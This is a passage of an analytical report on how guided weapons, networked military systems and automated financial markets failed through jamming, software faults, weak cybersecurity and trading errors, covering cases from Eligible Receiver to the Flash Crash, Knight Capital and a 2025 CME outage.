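The two versions of the GBU-39 show that GPS guidance alone did not determine how well a weapon performed. The Ukrainian assessment credited the air-dropped version's small size, which made it harder to detect and intercept. Small size would help it survive air defences, but doesn't explain how it resisted jamming. The Pentagon's acquisition chief said an adapted weapon, which outside experts identified as GLSDB, had failed for several reasons, including jamming, tactics and logistics.

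At one stage JDAMs were missing by 20 metres to 1.2 kilometres. The smaller misses are to be expected from a bomb that has lost GPS and fallen back on its instruments. The largest were 40 times the Air Force's figure for a bomb without GPS, so something else must have gone wrong. Ukraine's Soviet-designed aircraft may have given the bombs poor starting data, or false signals may have steered them off course.

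### Adaptations from 2023 to 2026

The United States and the manufacturers delivered improved JDAM guidance in May 2023, about three months after the bomb's introduction. This repair was far quicker than the M-code programme, but the improvement did not last. Russian forces increased their jamming over the summer, and the hit rate fell to its lowest point in July.

An antenna with several receiving elements can help a weapon keep the satellite signal despite jamming. A computer combines what the elements receive to cancel most, but not all, of the noise from the jammer's direction while keeping the signals from the satellites.

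Other adaptations rely less on GPS. Kyiv Post reported in 2024 that the United States planned to supply JDAMs with seekers that home in on jammers. Switching on a jammer would then expose it to attack, but the seekers would be little help in hitting other targets, such as bridges.

Storm Shadow compares the ground below it with a stored map, and some navigation systems match camera images to stored ones. Neither method needs a satellite, but flat or featureless ground gives them little to match, and cloud can block a camera's view just as it blocks a laser. Geer's advice to back up a system with one that fails differently applies well here, because jamming GPS does not interfere with either method.

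Ukrainian forces also adapted by sending drones to destroy known jammers before firing HIMARS rockets. This tactic worked in some cases. In January 2024 their commanders asked for M26 rockets, which are unguided and scatter small bombs over a wide area. Artillery crews still had ordinary shells, so they did not depend entirely on Excalibur.

Patt argued that speed of adaptation matters most. He said that Ukrainian units that could reprogram their own drones achieved about 50 per cent efficiency, while those that waited for companies to do it struggled to reach 20 per cent. He blamed the American approval process, called authorisation to operate, for slowing such changes, since it can take months or years. He was campaigning for faster approval, and units with their own programmers may have done better for other reasons. But if a radio in Ukraine needs replacing or reprogramming after about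 three months, as he said, a three-month wait for approval would be a serious problem.

The American services are developing longer-term alternatives, including navigation satellites in lower orbits and instruments that take bearings from the sun, moon and stars. GAO's October 2026 report found these projects fragmented and poorly coordinated, and the Pentagon agreed to look for programmes it could combine.

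### Whether adoption was a mistake

Buying satellite-guided bombs was a sound decision. For most of the next three decades the United States fought opponents with little ability to jam, and the alternatives were unguided bombs that usually missed or laser-guided bombs that failed in cloud. The designers also included a fallback in case the signal was lost. Waiting for a signal nobody could jam would have meant waiting indefinitely and dropping many more bombs to hit the same targets.

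Success against weak opponents made it easier to put off preparing for strong ones. In 2025 General Dan Caine, then the nominee to head the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that American electronic warfare skills had withered during 20 years of war in "permissive environments". He also considered several American electronic capabilities poorly protected from attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Caine*.

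American forces might fare better against jamming than Ukraine's did, because they have more advanced aircraft and stronger electronic countermeasures. But a senior Pentagon official said the department had expected jamming to defeat some of the weapons, which makes its slow work on receivers harder to excuse. The Pentagon began developing a remedy well before Excalibur failed in Ukraine, yet 18 years after the first M-code satellite was launched, most of its weapons still could not use the signal.

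## 1997 to 2026: What tests of networked weapons found

From the 1990s, the US armed forces connected more and more of their equipment to computer networks. Jamming interferes with a signal that a weapon needs, but a network can let an attacker reach the weapon's own software. Most of the public evidence about this danger comes from tests and accidents, since armed forces rarely disclose successful attacks.

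### Eligible Receiver

Slate's *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (2016), an excerpt from a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, explains that military technicians had been detecting frequent intrusions into their networks, but few senior officers cared. To get their attention, Kenneth Minihan, the NSA's director, proposed that his own testers attack the networks for real during the Joint Staff's annual exercise, Eligible Receiver.

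About 30 NSA specialists carried out the attack in mid-1997. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack*, they had to use laptops from local shops and software from the internet, and could attack only unclassified systems. They still got into the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's main command post. SC Media's *Book ‘Dark Territory’ chronicles how NSA hacked DoD command-control systems* says they got in on the first day and had broken into the department's entire network within four days. The Los Angeles Times says the testers had almost three months, perhaps because it counted their preparations.

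The testers were not allowed to attack classified systems, so the exercise revealed little about them. But it showed that an attacker did not need the resources of a large intelligence service to succeed.

In February 1998 intruders, two of them Californian teenagers, broke into unclassified military computers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in a briefing that this episode, known as Solar Sunrise, confirmed the exercise's findings, including the lack of an effective warning system. The department set up a 24-hour watch and installed software to detect intruders at key points. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, traces the origins of US Cyber Command to the exercise.

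### The Yorktown stops

On 21 September 1997 the cruiser USS Yorktown lost its engines off Virginia without any attack. The Navy was using the ship to test personal computers running Windows NT, part of its turn to commercial products, so that it could operate with fewer sailors. Route Fifty's *Smart Ship inquiry a go* (1998) and Route Fifty's *Navy* (1998) describe what happened:

1. A petty officer calibrating a fuel valve entered a zero into a database.
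2. The software tried to divide by zero.
3. The error overflowed an area of memory and crashed computers across the ship's network.
4. The crew lost control of the propulsion system.

Accounts differ about how serious this was. Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer who worked for the fleet, said the ship had to be towed into port. Fleet officials denied this and said it had been stopped for less than three hours. *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* quotes a memorandum by Vice Admiral Henry Giffin, who wrote that this was the control system's only propulsion failure since May 1997, when the Navy froze the software's configuration.

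The Navy blamed human error and said Windows NT was not at fault. The company that made the control system said its latest version would have handled the zero safely, according to Route Fifty's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash* (1998). The company wanted to sell that version, but its explanation is more convincing than the Navy's because people often mistype numbers, and a program that controls a warship's engines should reject an impossible value. Neither explanation accounts for why one program's error crashed so many computers, so Windows NT may have contributed.

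### Anyone could watch the Predator's video

The Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft, sent video to troops and commanders over an unencrypted link. In December 2009, *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, 2009) reported that militants in Iraq had been recording the video with a program that cost $25.95. Officials had known for years that the link was unencrypted. Most of the following history comes from CBS News' *U.S. was Warned of Predator Drone Hacking*, and the report about 2004 comes from *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* (De Luce, 2009).

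| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1996 | A Pentagon acquisition chief says that satellite broadcasts will carry the video to anyone within the beam. He presents this as an advantage |
| 1999 | An Air Force major notes in a presentation that the Predator uses unencrypted links. The Pentagon cancels an aircraft that could have replaced it and encrypted its signals |
| 2002 | CBS reports that a British satellite hobbyist has found a NATO video feed from Kosovo |
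| 2004 | Senior officers reportedly dismiss the risk |
| 2005 | A report for the CIA's director concludes that Saddam Hussein's government had probably downloaded drone video before the 2003 invasion |
| 2008–09 | American forces find recorded video on captured militants' laptops |

The Pentagon had assumed that local adversaries would not know how to exploit the weakness, according to officials in the original report, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'*. That assumption may have been reasonable in Bosnia in the 1990s, but it was much less so after a hobbyist had exploited it, and cheap software later made doing so easy.

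There were practical reasons to leave the link unencrypted. The manufacturer had designed the system in the early 1990s, when encryption was less common, and adding it later would have been expensive. Schneier, in *Intercepting Predator Video*, argues that managing the keys was harder than encrypting the data. Every soldier who needed the video would have needed the current key, and the keys would have needed replacing whenever the enemy captured a receiver. A soldier with the wrong key would have seen nothing, which could be more dangerous than letting the enemy watch too.

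The militants could not steer the aircraft. Peter Singer, a scholar at the Brookings Institution, told the Los Angeles Times (2009) that they were "listening in" rather than "hacking in." They could still learn which areas American forces were watching. The harm is hard to measure, because a militant who moved after recognising his own street on the video would leave no record of it.

Of these three episodes, the Predator best illustrates a government accepting a known vulnerability until an enemy used it. When the reports appeared in 2009, the Air Force kept at least 38 drones, either Predators or the larger Reapers, over Iraq and Afghanistan at all times. It could hardly have grounded them while engineers worked on encryption.

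### The Defense Science Board's study

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) drew on an 18-month study by a 24-member task force, which received more than 50 briefings. It reported that small teams of official testers, using tools anyone could download, regularly stopped American forces from carrying out their missions in exercises. The disruption was typically so severe that the organisers had to restart the exercise without the testers.

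The organisers had a good reason, since troops who have travelled a long way to train need working equipment. But starting again meant commanders got less practice fighting without their networks. In February 2011 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered all exercises to begin including realistic cyber attacks.

The board sorted attackers by what they could do. The least capable mainly use known vulnerabilities, while better-funded groups can discover new ones. A few states can spend billions of dollars and several years planting vulnerabilities in well-protected systems, for example by altering parts before delivery. The board thought good defences could stop the least capable attackers but could not reliably stop these states.

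It therefore considered securing every weapon against the most capable attackers neither feasible nor affordable, and recommended protecting nuclear forces and a small part of the conventional forces. For example, the Air Force might isolate 20 aircraft from the rest of a fleet of hundreds. This would preserve some ability to fight if the networks failed. But 20 aircraft of the same design would share any flaw already in their software, and they would still need fuel, parts and orders.

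The exercises showed that a few testers could disrupt military missions within days. That was serious, but it does not support the board's comparison of the possible consequences of a cyber attack to those of a nuclear one.

### How testers took control of weapons

In 2018 GAO published the first of its reports devoted to cybersecurity in weapons acquisition. Its staff reviewed test reports on selected weapons from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed officials from nine programmes. Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had vulnerabilities that could stop a weapon from doing its job. Individual tests produced results like these:

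| What the testers tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| Getting in | Two people gained access to one weapon in an hour and full control in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds |
| Using their access | One team watched operators' screens live and could manipulate the system. Another made a message appear telling users to insert two quarters to continue |
| Copying data | One team downloaded 100 gigabytes |
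| Staying hidden | One team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing |
| Seeing whether operators could recover | Operators of one weapon needed outside help to restore it |

The testers mostly used simple methods. Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which testers looked up on the internet. Another system gave each user only the access needed for his job but did not encrypt its internal messages, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password in them and log in as the administrator. Sometimes a basic scan, which many attackers would try first, shut down parts of a system. In one case the testers had to stop because of safety concerns.

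Operators often missed the attacks even when the equipment detected them. One weapon's intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but operators ignored it because it was always red. Another test team rebooted a system, briefly preventing it from carrying out its mission, and the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. NORAD officers recognised false warnings in 1980 partly because the numbers looked strange, but the operators in these tests were used to strange behaviour, so ordinary faults can hide an attack.

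Some weapons did better. One kept out remote attackers, but not people with physical access. A Pentagon test official told GAO that the speed of a break-in is a poor measure of security, since a determined enemy could spend months or years on it. That is fair, but the password guessed in nine seconds still shows that some attacks took little effort.

### Repeated findings and doubtful officials

Programme offices already knew about some of the weaknesses. On one weapon, they had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same ones to take control again. Officials said they had found a solution but that it had not been put in place because of a contractor's error. On another weapon, testers used 10 vulnerabilities from earlier assessments.

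Many officials nevertheless told GAO that their weapons were secure, including some whose weapons had never had a cybersecurity test. They pointed to lists of security controls, such as firewalls and restrictions on users. Testers routinely defeated controls like these when programmes had set them up badly. Before about 2014, some programmes had tried to avoid testing, arguing that they had no cybersecurity requirements to meet.

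Officials who had received bad results often called the tests unrealistic, arguing that testers got more access and more information about the design than an enemy would have. The testers replied that the information made up for their lack of time and money. The Defense Science Board's findings support the testers, because adversaries had already stolen large amounts of design information from the Defense Department and its contractors. A real enemy might therefore know a good deal about a weapon before attacking it.

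### What the tests could not show

The tests probably missed many vulnerabilities. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with a weapon. An attacker working 40 hours a week for six months would have about 1,040 hours, or 25 times as many. Testers also looked for the easiest way in rather than trying to list every flaw.

Weapons programmes barred testers from some routes of attack. One weapon used its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. In another case, security concerns kept the testers off classified networks. The tests generally left out industrial control systems, the computers that operate physical equipment such as a ship's engines, and they did not look for counterfeit parts.

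GAO's findings could also overstate the risk. They are strong evidence of vulnerabilities but much weaker evidence of how often weapons would fail in battle. GAO did not name the weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether a finding concerned a missile or a radio. Programmes may have repaired some flaws before the weapons entered service. A tester who takes over a terminal has not shown that an enemy could reach it during a war, or at a useful moment.

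Secrecy made repairs harder. The department usually classifies vulnerabilities in fielded weapons as top secret or higher, which hides them from enemies but also from many of its own engineers. Officials who assessed weapons across the department could not tell one programme about a specific flaw in another, so designers could repeat a mistake that the department had already found elsewhere.

### Twenty-two years of general warnings

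GAO listed the main public warnings that preceded its report:

| Year | Source | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | National Research Council | Society is more exposed as computers spread into physical processes |
| 1996 | GAO | Attackers have seized control of entire defence systems, many of which support functions such as weapons |
| 1997 | GAO | Connected systems are much more vulnerable to anonymous intruders |
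| 2004 | GAO | A military network based on internet protocols shares the vulnerabilities of the internet |
| 2007 | Defense Science Board | The military depends on technology of very uneven trustworthiness |
| 2013 | Defense Science Board | Any device with software is a possible target, including weapons |

Like the CIA director's warning of 1998, these named no particular weapon or flaw. The department's leaders could still have acted on them by changing the rules for every programme, but they concentrated on protecting office networks and systems such as those for accounting. Until 2015 the department's main requirements policy contained no instruction to include resistance to cyber attack among a weapon's most important capabilities. Officials also did not consider cybersecurity when they compared possible designs, so they could choose a more vulnerable one without knowing it.

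### What changed after 2014

The department started to change its rules before GAO's report, issuing or revising at least 15 policies and guides from 2014 onwards. One required operational tests to cover cyber threats as rigorously as other threats. Another extended the Risk Management Framework, the department's process for authorising computer systems, more widely to weapons. Under the framework, a programme works out how important a system is, then chooses and installs security controls. The controls are assessed before an official authorises the system, and the programme keeps monitoring them afterwards.

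Congress also ordered the department to evaluate the vulnerabilities of every weapon by the end of 2019. None of these measures followed a publicly known loss of a weapon to hackers. Tests and audits played a larger part in prompting them, which is evidence that governments sometimes make repairs before a disaster. But the measures came late for weapons whose designs were already fixed, and GAO thought in 2018 that it was too early to tell whether the measures were working.

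The department also had trouble finding people to do the work. Programmes needed staff who understood cybersecurity, the weapon and the purchasing process. Private companies could pay top security experts more than $200,000 a year, far above the government's pay scale, and testers tended to leave once they had gained experience.

In 2021 GAO found that testing had increased and guidance had improved, but some contracts still left out cybersecurity requirements. A contractor has little reason to build something the contract does not require, and the government usually has to pay extra to add it later.

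In September 2025 the department announced a successor to the Risk Management Framework, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which relies more on automated checks and continuous monitoring. This could shorten the long waits for approval that slowed changes to equipment in Ukraine. An automated check can quickly confirm that a firewall is present and up to date, but it is less likely to find the kind of problem GAO described in 2018, where testers got past controls that were in place.

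### The test office loses most of its staff

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, oversees many of these tests and reports on them to Congress. The armed services' own test organisations run the tests, so DOT&E provides a second opinion from outside the service that wants the weapon.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that the law did not require or that others duplicated. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that he cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. He expected to save $300 million a year.

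The office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list in 2025, or about 1.4 for each civilian post before the cut and nearly 6 afterwards. The comparison is rough, because the posts include administrative staff but not military staff, and the office later shortened its list. But staff who assess weapons told GAO that they had to take on more programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". In August 2026 the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a letter to Hegseth that called the cut "costly and reckless" and complained that the department had given no analysis to justify it. Elizabeth Warren is a political opponent of the administration, but GAO's auditors had reached a similar view of the cut's effects.

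The department wants to test less because it wants weapons sooner, and delays are a real problem. The 2025 and 2026 editions of GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* both found that it was still struggling to deliver new technology quickly and within budget. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) proposes to reduce or eliminate the traditional separation between tests by contractors, developers and operational testers. It also calls for finding cyber vulnerabilities early, when they are cheaper to fix.

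Early testing is a good idea, and GAO has criticised the department for not building it into the rules for most weapons spending. A contractor's test can catch a weak password before production, but the contractor has a reason to describe the results favourably, so someone outside the programme still has to check them.

That check is weakest for weapons on the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route that skips some usual steps. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand its oversight of these programmes. By February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 of them, and its staff warned that the services could use the faster route to avoid tests the law requires. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), auditors asked whether DOT&E now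 needs an explicit requirement to oversee these programmes.

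## 2005 to 2026: Markets that fail at machine speed

In 2005 computers already handled most trading in Nasdaq shares, but people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange still handled most trading in the shares listed there. The SEC then rewrote its rules in a way that favoured electronic trading. Within a few years computers were trading with one another in thousandths of a second, and a mistake could cost a firm hundreds of millions of dollars before its staff found the cause.

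### A rule that favoured automatic prices

Shares in one company trade in several markets at once, so a broker may buy at a worse price than another market is offering. Traders call this a trade-through. The SEC's *Regulation NMS* (2005) estimated that about one in 40 trades was a trade-through.

The exchanges had an older agreement to avoid trade-throughs, but it treated prices quoted on the floor the same as prices at which a computer could trade automatically. Suppose the floor offered a share at $29.99 and an electronic market offered it at $30.00. The buyer's order had to go to the floor first. A machine could respond in about one second, but a person on the floor might take 15, and by then both offers could be gone.

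The new Order Protection Rule, or Rule 611, required markets to respect better prices elsewhere only if an order could reach them immediately and automatically. The electronic market could now ignore the floor's $29.99. The SEC also ended exchanges' share of market-data revenue for manual quotations, so an exchange that kept its prices manual would lose income as well as protection.

The SEC expected the rules to bring "a significant expansion of automated trading". In October 2006 the New York exchange began to offer fully automated access to its quotations, and the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) calls Regulation NMS an important impetus for the change. It gives these figures for shares listed in New York:

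| Measure | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| New York exchange's share of the trading | 79.1% | 25.1% |
| Its average time to execute a small order | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Shares traded per day, all markets | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion |
| Trades per day, all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

Trading also became cheaper. Part of the cost of trading is the spread, the gap between the best price at which an investor can buy and the best price at which he can sell. Someone who buys 1,000 shares and immediately sells them loses $62.50 if the spread is 6.25 cents, but $10 if it is one cent. American share prices moved in steps of 6.25 cents until the markets switched to one-cent steps in 2001, so some of the saving came before Regulation NMS and had little to do with speed.

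Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld tried to isolate the effect of automation in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011). In 2003 the New York exchange had automated quotation updates for some shares before others, so they could compare the two groups. They found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, mainly for large companies. This is good evidence for automation, but weaker evidence for the rule, which came in 2005.

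The SEC adopted Rule 611 by three votes to two. According to Mondaq's *The SEC Takes Aim At The Trade-Through Rule* (2026), the dissenters argued that it would constrain competition and stifle innovation. This objection did not address the risk that machines might fail.

The SEC raised the danger of failure in January 2010. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly for their own profit, then typically accounted for at least half of all trading volume. The SEC asked whether their speed and message traffic threatened the markets' systems, and whether many firms with similar strategies could suffer losses together. It also noted that the share markets had worked smoothly through record volumes in the 2008 financial crisis. Comments were due by 21 April, 15 days before the Flash Crash.

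### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek government debt. Shortly after 2:40 p.m. they dropped another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered most of that loss almost as fast. At its lowest the Dow was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, on the day.

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. The joint findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) describe this sequence:

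1. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. They were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company wanted to protect shares it owned against a fall.
2. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume that the whole market had traded in the previous minute. It ignored price and time.
3. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts, then started to sell them. With few other buyers, they passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
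4. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

The volume rule was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. If 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program tries to sell 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 100,000 a minute, it tries to sell 9,000, even if no new investor wants to buy. The program sold more when trading got busier, unlike the portfolio insurance of 1987, which sold more when prices fell. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size by the same company, which took price and time into account, had lasted more than five hours.

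The pause in Chicago did not cover individual shares. Many firms' computers had stopped trading because prices were moving so strangely, and staff needed time to decide whether to resume. Some sell orders were then matched with one-cent quotations that dealers had posted only because they were required to quote a price. Computers that traded in milliseconds were also receiving some old prices. According to ForexLive's *CFTC-SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010), the New York exchange's quotations for 1,665 securities ran 5 to 20 seconds late, or more, for over five minutes.

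Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes before. This reversed the losses of people who had sold good shares for pennies. But a firm that had bought at a low price in one market and sold in another could have one of those trades cancelled but not the other, and that risk gave it a reason to stop trading in the next crisis.

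### Who or what started it

The Chicago exchange defended the fund company, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume in that future, and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was running. The exchange earned fees from this trading and had a reputation to protect, but its figures are hard to dismiss. By the regulators' own account, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause and sold the other 40,000 while prices were recovering.

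Nanex, a market-data company, examined the program's trades and argued that it had mostly posted offers and waited for buyers, instead of pushing the price down. Other researchers looked at what everyone else was doing:

- David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara, in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (2011), found that orders had become increasingly one-sided for hours beforehand, which made it riskier for dealers to keep trading.
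- Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), found that high-frequency traders did not start the fall but made it worse. They traded in much the same way as on other days, and so gave no support when other buyers disappeared.
- Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash* (2019), found that the usual trading between the futures and a matching fund of shares broke down shortly before the worst of the fall, so buyers in one market no longer helped the other.

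In April 2015 American prosecutors added another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. He had used a program to place large orders to sell the same future and then cancel them before anyone could accept, so other traders saw what looked like heavy selling. This is a form of spoofing that uses false orders instead of false radio signals. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

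His guilt does not show that he caused the crash. By the CFTC's account, he switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. Joseph Grundfest, the former SEC commissioner who had compiled the bibliography on the 1987 crash, examined the order data with Eric Aldrich and Gregory Laughlin. They concluded that the unsettled market and the large sale explained the crash better than his orders did. The sale and the false orders probably both pushed prices down in a market with few buyers, and nobody has shown that either alone would have caused the crash.

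Regulators could act without settling this. From June 2010 they introduced pauses for individual shares, and they later banned the one-cent placeholder quotations. They lowered the threshold for the first market-wide circuit breaker from a 10 per cent fall to 7 per cent, which the market reached on four days in March 2020. On 24 August 2015, however, nearly 1,300 pauses in individual shares and funds added to the confusion, because traders could not price a fund while some of the shares it held were not trading.

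### Knight Capital loses $460 million

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10 per cent of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it nearly destroyed itself without help from any attacker. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the fault back nine years:

| Date | What happened |
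|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a function called Power Peg but leaves the code on its servers |
| 2005 | Programmers move the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. They do not test it again |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs new code that should replace Power Peg, but misses one server of eight. Nobody checks his work |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system begins to send emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff receive 97 before trading starts |
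| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server begins to send orders without stopping |

The programmers had also reused an old switch. On seven servers it turned on the new code, but on the eighth it turned on Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept trading after it had filled the customers' orders. Knight turned 212 orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning.

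Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers. The old code was still on those servers, so the switch began to activate Power Peg there too.

Knight lost more than $460 million:

$460,000,000 ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

At that speed, a five-minute telephone call to find out who was responsible cost about $51 million.

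An existing rule should have prevented this. The SEC's Market Access Rule, proposed in January 2010 and adopted that November, required brokers to block erroneous orders and to stop trading automatically at preset financial limits. Most of it had applied since July 2011. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected the limit to any system that could stop orders. The two positions together reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million per second. At that average rate, a working limit would have stopped the orders in less than a second.

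Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. Its staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the program that sent the orders went wrong. Weapons officials similarly trusted their lists of controls, even though the Defense Department's own testers routinely defeated those controls. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that system but did not look for similar dangers in others.

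The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule, less than 3 per cent of what the mistake had cost the firm. Knight had merged with a rival in July 2013, before the fine. Since the loss was so much larger than the fine, a bigger fine might not have made the firm more careful. An inspection of the limit before August 2012 would have been more useful.

### Intruders at Nasdaq, the SEC and a Chinese bank

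In the same years, intruders broke into several institutions that the markets rely on. In October 2010 Nasdaq found suspicious files on its servers, in a web service that company directors used to share confidential documents. It disclosed the intrusion in February 2011 and said it had no evidence that the attackers had reached its trading systems.

Reuters reported later that year that investigators had found outdated software and missing security patches at Nasdaq. Bloomberg Businessweek's *How Russian Hackers Stole the Nasdaq* (2014) added that the attackers had used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Investigators first feared sabotage, but later thought the intruders might have wanted to copy the exchange's technology. If both reports are right, Nasdaq had neglected some known weaknesses but could not have patched those two vulnerabilities before the attack.

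The SEC had trouble protecting its own computers too. Companies file their results through its EDGAR system, and they could submit a test filing first to check that the real one would work. Some put real, unpublished results in these tests. Between May and October 2016, hackers stole thousands of these test filings and passed them to traders, who bought or sold shares before at least 157 announcements and made at least $4.1 million, according to the charges the SEC brought in 2019.

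GAO had reported weaknesses in the SEC's protection of its financial systems in several audits, including one in April 2016, just before the thefts began. Those audits were specific enough to justify repairs across the agency, but GAO is not known to have reported the flaw that the thieves exploited. The SEC patched that flaw in 2016 without realising what the thieves had gained. It learned in August 2017 that someone might have traded on the stolen information, and told the public the next month. By then, the SEC had for almost two years required exchanges to report intrusions promptly.

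The most disruptive of the three attacks came in November 2023. Criminals used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against the New York broker owned by the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC). The broker, which settled trades in US Treasury securities for other firms, disconnected its systems and could no longer deliver securities or payments electronically.

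Bloomberg reported that staff sent settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick. According to Reuters, the broker temporarily owed BNY Mellon $9 billion, until the broker's Chinese parent supplied money. BNY Mellon is the successor to the Bank of New York, which had needed an emergency loan from the Federal Reserve in 1985. Manual delivery worked because the broker was fairly small, and messengers could hardly have handled settlement for one of the main clearing banks.

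A security researcher observed that the broker had been running a Citrix device without a patch that had been available for about a month. ICBC has not publicly confirmed that the attackers got in through that device. If they did, they exploited a known vulnerability, much like the thieves who breached Equifax in 2017.

### What Regulation SCI requires

In November 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, or Regulation SCI, which replaced its voluntary Automation Review Policy with rules that became binding on exchanges a year later. It covers stock and options exchanges, clearing agencies, the companies that combine market data, and the larger private trading venues. They have to:

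- set and test standards for the capacity, reliability and security of their systems;
- carry out a penetration test at least every three years;
- keep backup sites far enough away to survive the same disaster, with the aim of restarting trading by the next business day and the most critical systems within two hours;
- tell the SEC immediately about significant failures and intrusions, and send a written report within 24 hours.

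In 2024 the SEC fined the owner of the New York Stock Exchange $10 million because its companies had waited several days to report a 2021 intrusion. The owner had judged the intrusion minor, but the reporting rule is meant to let the SEC find out quickly whether other exchanges face the same attack.

Regulation SCI does not cover ordinary brokers, even large ones, unless they run a big enough trading venue. Its main rules would not have covered the program that ruined Knight, though the Market Access Rule did. In March 2023 the SEC proposed extending the regulation to the largest brokers, such as those with at least 10 per cent of trading in listed shares. Knight would have been close to that threshold. ICBC's broker was probably far too small to meet it, although the attack on that broker disrupted Treasury settlement that November.

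Brokers objected that they already had similar duties under other rules, and that customers could move to a competitor if one firm failed. The second objection is stronger for share trading, where many brokers compete, than for clearing, where a customer may need days to move. The SEC, under new leadership, withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so the gap remains.

### A cooling failure stops the futures market

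On the evening of 27 November 2025, the cooling system failed at a data centre in Aurora, Illinois. CME Group, which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, ran its main trading computers there. Trading in futures on shares, government bonds, oil and currencies stopped for about ten hours. Few Americans were trading because it was Thanksgiving, but investors in Asia and Europe lost their usual way to limit losses.

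CME had sold the building to CyrusOne, a data-centre company, in 2016 and rented space back. It had a backup site near New York but did not switch to it, because early information suggested the fault would be brief. That choice was defensible, since moving a live market can itself cause errors, but a backup is much less useful if managers cannot tell when to use it. CyrusOne later said that workers had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather.

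Regulation SCI did not apply, because the CFTC regulates futures exchanges under separate rules. Even if it had applied, its standard of restarting ordinary trading by the next business day might have allowed a ten-hour overnight stop. The SEC had asked in its 2010 release whether to treat data centres run by outside companies as part of an exchange. Its concern was fair access for traders, not cooling, but the outage showed how much an exchange can depend on a company that its regulator does not directly supervise.

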